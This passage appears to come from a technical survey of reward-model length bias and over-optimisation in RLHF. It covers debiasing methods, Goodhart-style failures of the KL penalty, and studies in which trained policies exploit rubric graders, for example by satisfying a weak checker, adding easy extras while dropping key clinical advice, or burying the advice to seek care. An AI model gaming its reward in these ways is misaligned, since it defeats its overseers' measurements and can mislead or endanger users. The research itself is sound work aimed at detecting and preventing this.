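| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Original plus random pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two of the datasets. On WebGPT it also removed nearly all of the reward model's accuracy, which suggests that the model had learned little besides length. Balancing was worthwhile on Stack. Accuracy fell by eight points, partly because the preferred answers in the test pairs still tended to be longer, but the policy trained on the balanced reward model beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's.

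On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair's margin over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero. The longer response had mostly won in the pairs that the reward models ordered correctly by a wide margin, and the shorter response had mostly won in the pairs they got badly wrong. They concluded that a small set of easy pairs dominates what a reward model learns, and that balancing the totals leaves such pairs in place. Another possible explanation for RLCD is that helpful replies contain more substance than unhelpful ones, and substance tends to come with length when a policy writes freely. The scores of a reward model that responded only to substance would then also correlate with length.

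The direction of the bias depends on the data. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, presumably because refusals are short.

### Reward models that penalise length

By 2026 the leading open reward models no longer had a simple preference for long answers, and some were biased against them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including three Skywork models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They collected an incorrect and a correct answer to each of a set of school maths problems. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. They then had a language model expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally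 often whether it is the original or the expanded version.

The DeBERTa model scored at chance when the correct answer was concise and did much better when it was verbose. Several of the newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, so they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Some penalty for tripling the length of a maths solution is reasonable, since the reader gains nothing, but it shouldn't outweigh correctness. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions, and any mistakes it added would also have lowered the scores.

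On ordinary chatbot prompts, the correlation between length and score within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Singhal and colleagues' models had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The comparison is rough because the prompts and responses differ, but those differences can't easily explain such a large gap.

### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

A longer response is sometimes better because of what it adds, such as a warning about a dangerous interaction in a reply about a medicine. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split what a judge rewards into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they estimate from its conditional entropy,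 a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Longer answers usually contain more information, which they think is why length raises win rates.

In a test of this, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. An answer pasted three times, which made it longer but added no information, won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Among GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers, the detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least often. Prompting GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

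So the judge rewarded extra content and penalised obvious padding. Extra content isn't always better, though, because a user who asks for the capital of France may not want the city's history. Hu and colleagues tested a prompted language model, and a trained reward model may behave differently. Still, their distinction between content and padding suggests a better test than comparing a short answer with a long one. A developer can compare a short answer, a padded version of it, and a third version, equal in length to the padded one, that adds something the user needs. A good reward model scores the third version highest and the padded version no higher than the short one.

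### Length-controlled win rates

The same problem affects evaluation of the finished policy, because a judge that favours long answers will credit a policy for writing more. The length-controlled win rate, which AlpacaEval introduced in 2024, corrects for this with a regression. In simplified form, it models the chance that the policy's answer beats the reference answer as

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\,\ell)$$

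where ℓ measures how much longer the policy's answer is. The regression estimates a and b from the judge's verdicts, and the length-controlled win rate is the predicted chance with ℓ set to zero. If a is 0.2, b is 0.6 and every answer has ℓ = 1, the raw win rate is 69% and the length-controlled one is 55%.

Setting ℓ to zero removes everything correlated with length, including useful information. If the policy's answers won because they included warnings that the reference answers lacked, the regression would attribute that advantage to b and discard it. Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead. With this method, DPO still improved the Tulu 2 models, but by less than the ordinary win rate indicated. Matching lengths avoids guessing the shape of the length effect, but the developer needs references at many lengths. The method also doesn't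 reward a policy for choosing the right length.

### Changing the training pairs

Singhal and colleagues' random pairs reduced the length correlation without lowering accuracy, which makes them more attractive than balancing. RRM similarly adds pairs that match an on-topic response against an off-topic one, in addition to its neutral pairs, which are ties between two off-topic responses.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained their own version of RRM on 70,000 pairs. It raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 85.93%, but lowered its accuracy on the safety part from 89.73% to 80.95%. A safe refusal often contains little about the prompt, so training that rewards staying on topic may lower the refusal's score. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM's neutral pairs to a Bradley-Terry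 model by penalising the squared score gap, so the original RRM might do better.

A developer can also make counterfactual pairs by rewriting a response so that only a surface feature changes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use such rewrites to decide how much each ordinary pair should count. For each chosen response they prepare versions with the formatting removed, redundant text cut or the tone made neutral. During training, they compare the pair's margin m with the margin m′ that results when a rewritten version takes the chosen response's place. Leaving aside an extra charge when the preference reverses, the pair's weight in the loss is

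$$w = \max\big(0.1,\ 1 - |m - m'|\big)$$

with the change averaged over the rewrites. If removing headings lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.9, the pair's weight is 0.4. If the margin barely moves, the pair keeps nearly its full weight, even if its chosen response is longer and covered in headings.

| Accuracy | 4-billion model, ordinary | 4-billion model, DynaCF | 8-billion model, ordinary | 8-billion model, DynaCF |
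|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

On the hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the smaller model's accuracy rose from below chance to about chance, and the larger model's ended only slightly above chance. The method added about 12% to the training cost.

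The weights have to be recalculated as the model learns. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score dropped to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. Treating the rewritten responses as additional preference pairs also did worse than using them only to set weights. The main risk comes from the rewrites, because the method uses software rules to determine what counts as redundant. For ordinary chat, a rewrite passes if it shares at least 55% of its tokens with the original, so some rewrites may remove content that the judge had good reason to prefer. Liu, Miao and colleagues didn't train a policy using either reward model.

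### Separating length inside the model

ODIN (2024) puts two linear heads on one network. Training makes the sum of their scores predict the judges' choices, while extra loss terms push one head's score to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other. The method needs little extra computation, but it assumes that quality and length are unrelated, so it undervalues longer answers if they really are better on average in the data.

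A related approach trains a second model to fit the bias. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model alongside one with 560 million parameters. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its inputs, which obscures the text's meaning but not its length. They trained the two models' combined outputs to predict the judge's choice, then kept only the large model.

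This can work because the pairwise loss gives little weight to pairs that are already ordered correctly by a wide margin. Once the small model scores longer responses higher, most pairs in which the longer response won fall into that group, so the large model learns mainly from pairs where length doesn't predict the winner. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the large model's scores were spread more evenly across response lengths than an ordinary reward model's. But the small model may also learn simple features that deserve a reward, such as the wording of a proper refusal, and the large model would then get less training signal for them.

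Lu and colleagues leave length alone and try to strengthen the link between the reward and the prompt. Their method, causal decomposition, assumes that a response combines what the prompt asked for with features unrelated to the prompt, such as wordiness or flattery. They trained a linear decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from a summary of the response, using four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Responses to the same prompt have different quirks, so the decoder does best by relying on what they share. Its reconstruction error e is low when the response makes it easy to recover the prompt. The reward model then trains on

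$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k\,(e_c - e_r)\big)$$

where k sets the strength of the correction. When the chosen response fits the prompt better, e_c − e_r is negative, and the reward model needs a wider margin to reach the same loss. In effect, it learns the ordinary score minus k times the error.

The decoder's error was lower for the original response than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of test cases. Its accuracy at telling chosen responses from rejected ones was 48.7%, about chance, so it adds information about relevance but not about which response people prefer. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, weighted by the number of pairs in each part.

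| Reward model | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | 9 billion, safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.46% | 83.22% | 89.73% |
| Lu and colleagues' version of RRM | 75.51% | 85.93% | 80.95% |
| Causal decomposition | 74.54% | 86.83% | 88.24% |

The rise from 83.22% to 86.83% applies only to the larger model. RRM achieves three-quarters of that gain, and it outperformed Lu and colleagues' method on the smaller model. Lu and colleagues reported their own method at the best value of k they tried, but left most of RRM's settings at the values its developers had recommended. The decoder treats refusals as off-topic, and safety accuracy fell slightly despite a threshold that switches the correction off in extreme cases.

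The effect on length was clearer when Lu and colleagues directly compared lengthened and shortened versions of the same helpful answers. The ordinary reward model scored one kind higher about three times as often as the other, while the corrected model scored each kind higher almost equally often. When the corrected model picked the best of eight responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9% and the raw win rate didn't change.

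### Correcting the scores afterwards

Developers can reduce length bias in a downloaded reward model without retraining it by using post-hoc calibration, a method from 2025. It fits a smooth curve to the scores of many responses plotted against their lengths, then subtracts from each score the curve's value at that response's length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested it on five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). When they pooled all the AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

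After the correction, the four leading models' scores correlated negatively with length within individual prompts, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On maths problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction. This can happen because a curve fitted across prompts mixes the effect of length with differences between prompts, as in the invented example with four responses. When the corrected scores were used to choose among several responses, the length-controlled win rate rose for two reward models and fell for two others, and one model's accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

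Fein and colleagues instead change the hidden state before the linear head reads it. They average the hidden states of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from the hidden state h of every response they score. With head weights u, the corrected score is

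$$r' = r - \langle p, h\rangle\,\langle u, p\rangle$$

The last factor is positive if the head rewards verbosity and negative if the head penalises it, so the same correction works on the old DeBERTa model and on newer models with the opposite bias.

For best-of-64 on AlpacaEval, the average correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five models. Accuracy on maths rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The average RewardBench 2 score fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this no worse than before, but their statistical test allowed for a drop of up to five points. For AlpacaEval, they used a direction built from AlpacaEval prompts rather than from maths problems, so the direction isn't universal. The method failed on sycophancy, where removing the direction for agreement with the user also reduced the reward for agreeing with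 users who were right.

### Penalising length during policy training

Finally, the developer can subtract a penalty for every token from the policy's reward. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers beat the standard PPO policy's only 44% of the time.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They did four runs at each penalty level.

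| | No charge | Highest charge |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

With the length penalty, the policy's responses became shorter, as intended, but also less accurate and more confident. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where blocking one way of raising the reward makes the policy use another. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" add tokens, which the penalty discourages, and reward models already score them lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward model accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the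 correct answer expressed uncertainty.

The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, because shorter answers may also have contributed by leaving the policy less room for reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem.

### Over-correction and substitution

Most corrections estimate how strongly scores depend on length and remove all of that dependence, which overcorrects when longer answers score higher partly because they are better. Suppose a reward model gives 0.8 points for every extra 100 words, of which 0.5 reflect the useful detail that longer answers usually contain and 0.3 reflect a preference for length itself. If the developer subtracts 0.8 points per 100 words, adding 100 words of typical useful detail no longer raises the score. Adding a 100-word warning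 whose content is worth 0.3 points lowers the score by 0.2, because the warning gains 0.3 for content and 0.3 for length but loses 0.8. Subtracting only 0.3 points per 100 words would be right, but the developer can't work out that figure from the total dependence alone.

Scores on a fixed test set can't show whether a correction has worked, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by holding the reward model, the correction and the test set constant and changing only the starting policy. Depending on the policy, the same correction can improve quality, lower it, or shift the reward to another feature. This happens because the developer estimates the correction on one set of responses, but training moves the policy towards different ones. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found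 none that reported enough to rule out such a shift. Twelve showed that the trained policy had improved, but didn't track which other features had changed.

As a remedy, they recommend training policies with and without the correction, or at least running best-of-n with each version of the reward model, then measuring both quality and features the correction didn't target. They suggest tracking length, stated confidence and sycophancy, with at least two different starting policies. They include sycophancy partly because it can accompany shorter answers. Among 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training runs with a length penalty.

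A policy penalised for length is also likely to use more formatting instead, though the evidence for this kind of substitution so far concerns confidence. Suppose a 25-token sentence adds 0.5 points to the score and a 5-token heading adds 0.3. Without a length penalty, the policy gains more from the sentence. With a penalty of 2 points per 100 tokens, it gains nothing from the sentence but still gains 0.2 from the heading. Some corrections already treat formatting as a set of separate biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers as well as characters, and DynaCF's rewrites remove headings and bullet points. A developer who corrects only length can check whether formatting increases by training policies with and without the correction and counting the headings, bullet points and bold text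 per 100 words in their answers.

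## Responses that the comparisons rarely cover

A reward model has to score many responses unlike any that judges compared. Some answer unusual requests or suit users whose preferences few judges share. Some are better than anything the writers of the training responses could produce. Others are odd, such as an answer that states its conclusion five times. The starting policy almost never produces these odd responses, and they become common only when training rewards them.

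A developer who knows which requests are unusual can test them separately. Suppose 1% of prompts are about beekeeping, and the reward model ranks 50% of the beekeeping pairs correctly and 80% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 79.7%, so the problem is hard to see there, but it would be clear from a test set of 400 beekeeping pairs. Exceptional responses are harder to test, though an expert or a stronger model can write some. Oddities are the hardest to test, because the developer doesn't know in advance what they will look like.

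Random test pairs rarely include a response that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses is overrated in this way. Only about 0.2% of test pairs contain one, so even if the model gets every such pair wrong, its accuracy drops by only 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n responses, so one overrated response is enough to spoil the result. The n responses include at least one 1.6% of the time when n is 16 and 63% of the time when n is 1,000.

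Reinforcement learning can make the same fault appear in most responses. Suppose the fault adds one point to the score, all responses without it score the same, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. If 0.1% of responses have the fault before training, 96% have it under the optimal policy.

### A good fit and a bad policy

A reward model can fit its comparisons more and more closely while the policy that maximises its score stays bad. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved this for a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features, θ·φ, like a linear head on a frozen network. As before, Δφ is the difference in features within a pair, and Σ is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ, here over n compared pairs. If the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with true weights θ*, training finds weights θ̂ that satisfy,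 with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta - \theta^*)} \ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features and C depends on how large the scores can get. The left side is the typical error in the margin over the compared pairs, and the bound on it halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. The bound allows any error in a direction that no pair covers, the same gap that connectivity measures.

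Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four responses, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response falls at least 0.1 points short of the best response on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose A is the best of three responses, and judges compare A with B in all but one of n comparisons and A with C in the last. C's true quality is one point below A's, so C wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, C has never lost, and training raises its score as far as it can. The policy then picks C, which is one point worse than A, so its average shortfall is at least 0.27 points however large n is.

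A pessimistic estimate avoids this by giving each response the lowest score that the comparisons make plausible:

$$r_{\text{low}} = \hat\theta \cdot (\phi - v) - f\sqrt{(\phi - v)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\phi - v)}$$

Here v is a reference point, such as the most common features in the data, f is a margin of error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. With A as the reference point, the square root for B stays about the same as n grows, so the deduction shrinks toward zero. C appears in only one comparison, so its square root grows roughly as √n and cancels the shrinking of f. The deduction for C therefore doesn't shrink toward zero, and the policy keeps choosing A if f is large enough. In the problem with four responses, the loss under the pessimistic estimate shrinks as 1/√n.

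The repair requires a coverage condition: the same square root, calculated for the average features of the best policy's responses, must stay bounded. Judges must therefore have compared responses that resemble the best ones, but they needn't have compared the bad ones. If the data don't cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds against any policy that they do cover. Pessimism therefore protects against unusual responses that the reward model overrates, but it also gives up exceptional responses that nobody compared.

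Nobody can compute this deduction exactly for a neural network whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses like those in the data. It is rough because it penalises distance from the starting policy even where judges have made plenty of comparisons.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking small changes in a policy's quality takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and used them to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and tracked the 6-billion-parameter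 model's scores for the policy's outputs.

The true score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast quality first rises, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000.

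Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 responses. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion responses, so best-of-n can hardly lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, though it moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement.

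Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. At a given distance, the true score was the same with and without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

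Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation and their labels contained no noise, so the fitted numbers are of historical interest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement learning curve fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

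Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, no policy can gain more than

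$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second term comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about any others. It can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, and the expected best of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above average. The limit on KL should therefore grow with log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons spread evenly over 1,000 prompts, p is 1/1,000 and log(pM) is 5.7, about the KL divergence of best-of-800. This figure is only a rough guide, because the theory gives only the rate of growth. Increasing the comparisons per prompt from 300 to 90,000 would double the logarithm but raise the attainable gain by only 41%.

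To test the rule, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. The good fit is a little surprising, because the theory assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses nobody compared, while a reward model is meant to infer the quality of those responses. Perhaps features shared between responses help less in finding the best ones than in ranking average ones, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

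### When a KL penalty fails

Noise is the simplest explanation of over-optimisation, but simple noise can't explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an independent error, with quality and error both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for positive errors. If the errors vary as much as quality does, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. Gao and colleagues pointed out that, with noise of this kind, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

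*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as their size grows. It proves that, with such errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in quality.

Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t². A policy behaves like the starting model, except that 1% of the time it produces a response with an error above 1,000. Its average score rises by about 20 points, and the KL divergence is only 0.08. If it instead produces responses with errors above 100,000 one time in 10,000, the average rises by the same 20 points at a KL divergence of 0.001. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is then a ten-thousandth of a point. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t), which is light-tailed, the same 20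 points would require a KL divergence of at least 17. The penalty fails in the heavy-tailed case because a very rare change in behaviour adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, however large its reward.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama and an average score only about 0.02 higher. A sample of 16,000 texts would probably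 miss faults that occur once in a million, and both reward models are now old.

If reward models are light-tailed, something else must cause over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues also proved that loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit when error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. In practice quality falls, so at least one of these assumptions must be false. Independence is the most likely to be false, and Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt it.

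A reward model's errors can depend on quality without being extreme. Suppose the training pairs contain answers of 100 to 300 words, and quality rises by one point per 100 words. The reward model extends that pattern to longer answers, but real quality peaks at 4 points for 400 words and then drops by a point per 100 words. An 800-word answer scores 8 but has a real quality of 0. The scores have no heavy tail, yet the error grows as quality falls past 400 words. A KL penalty helps only by stopping the policy before it gets far past 400 words, which fits the finding that the penalty acts like early stopping.

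### Accuracy at the top of the scale

*Chasing the Tail*, which compared pairs from the policy with pairs from a stronger model, also contains a theory of which errors matter most. It assumes that the qualities of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the reward model's scores are spread the same way but may belong to the wrong responses. The ideal policy's average quality is then

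$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

where q(u) is the true quality of a response with score u and β is the KL penalty coefficient. The exponential gives high scores most of the weight. With β at 0.1, responses in the top tenth of scores make up 63% of what the policy writes, and those in the bottom half make up less than 1%.

The table applies the formula to two kinds of error from *Chasing the Tail*, and its last row covers an unusual case. The starting policy's average quality is 0.5, and the three values of β correspond to KL divergences of 1.3, 3.6 and 5.9.

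| Reward model's error | Pairs ranked correctly | Quality, β = 0.1 | Quality, β = 0.01 | Quality, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Best 10% of responses in reverse order | 99% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Other 90% in reverse order | 19% | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Worst 0.1% of responses scored above all others | 99.8% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A reward model that gets 81% of pairs wrong can still train an excellent policy, provided it ranks the best tenth of responses correctly. This supports the paper's claim that the result depends on accuracy among the best responses. But reversing the order of the best tenth lowers the policy's quality by only about 0.1, because the policy still writes responses better than 90% of what it wrote before. The error in the last row does far more damage under heavy optimisation, yet it would barely change the result of an ordinary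 accuracy test. Because the formula weights responses by their score rather than their quality, a developer has to check the highest-scoring responses, whether they are excellent or just odd.

### Rubrics for telling good answers from better ones

The policy rarely writes excellent responses, so the comparisons contain few of them. Training an ordinary reward model on a stronger model's responses can teach it superficial features. *Chasing the Tail* therefore replaces the reward model with a rubric grader. Each prompt has its own weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of those criteria that the response meets.

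GPT-4.1 drafts the rubric from the prompt, and the researchers use the rubric to score a pool of responses from strong models. They then show GPT-4.1 the top two responses and have it add or refine a criterion based on the difference between them. They score the pool again and repeat the process. For one patient with serious symptoms, two good answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about recommending urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

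The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained on medical prompts. Great responses come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where they come from a wider set of strong models. Good responses come from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Rubric | Win rate, judged by GPT-4.1 | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 |
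| Refined on one pair of great responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four pairs of great, diverse responses | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The refined rubrics also delayed over-optimisation. In longer runs, policies trained on the first drafts peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains until late in training. By design, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1. HealthBench is a more independent check, though it also scores answers with rubrics.

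### How policies exploit rubrics

Studies from 2026 found that policies over-optimise rubrics too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics. One language model checked whether responses met the criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical checker, the policy learned to satisfy the checker more than the criteria. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

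A better checker solved only part of the problem. The panel of three models preferred the trained medical policy to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

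A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 8.6% rewards avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. On HealthBench, which physicians wrote, presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight, so a higher HealthBench score is only limited evidence of a better answer.

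*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up a fixed number of points for each criterion lets a policy miss the one decision that matters and make up the loss with easy extras. The researchers demonstrated this incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

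As these incentives suggest, training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had held out of training. When told only that a baby had a fever, the policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried. Shortening answers by 42% didn't recover the lost points, so length alone wasn't the cause.

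Grouping the same criteria, and awarding points only when a policy met a whole group, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also adds conditions that void a group's points, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 35.0 on the case-specific criteria and 36.8 on the physician criteria, where the untrained policy scored 54.1. The damage also depended on the subject. Judges without a rubric preferred the trained policies in dialogue and writing.

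Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. Without dropout, a stronger judge's medical score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak in medicine hardly changed (31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it), so stopping at the right time would have done about as well there, but identifying that time requires a trustworthy judge.

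None of these studies tested rubrics refined by the method in *Chasing the Tail*, so they don't refute its results, but they cast doubt on the idea that explicit criteria are hard to exploit. Refining a rubric on pairs of excellent answers fits it to the differences between those answers, and a policy optimised against the rubric may develop faults that none of them have. Adding weak answers with high rubric scores to the pool would give the rubric writer a chance to penalise such faults.

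### New comparisons from the current policy

*Chasing the Tail* calls regular collection of new human feedback the standard remedy for over-optimisation, though slow and costly. It works because optimisation exposes the reward model's errors. In the example with β at 0.1, a fault that affected 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses affects 96% of the trained policy's, so a judge who reads a handful of the trained policy's responses will notice it.

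The developer should compare the current policy's responses with older ones as well as with each other. The reward model can learn to penalise a fault only from pairs in which exactly one response has it. If 96% of the current policy's responses share a fault, only about 8% of pairs drawn entirely from that policy meet this condition. If each pair instead matches a current response with one from the starting policy, and the starting policy's responses lack the fault, about 96% of pairs meet it.

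New comparisons don't fix the reward model permanently, because the next round of training may expose another fault. The developer also has to stop training often enough that the policy doesn't lose good behaviour between rounds. Still, collecting new comparisons is the only remedy here that adds people's judgements of the policy's current responses.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, which may differ in their random starting weights, their training pairs or their base models. The developer can use the average score, or the lowest score to be more cautious. If one of three models scores a response 3 points too high and the other two score it correctly, the average is 1 point too high and the lowest score is correct.

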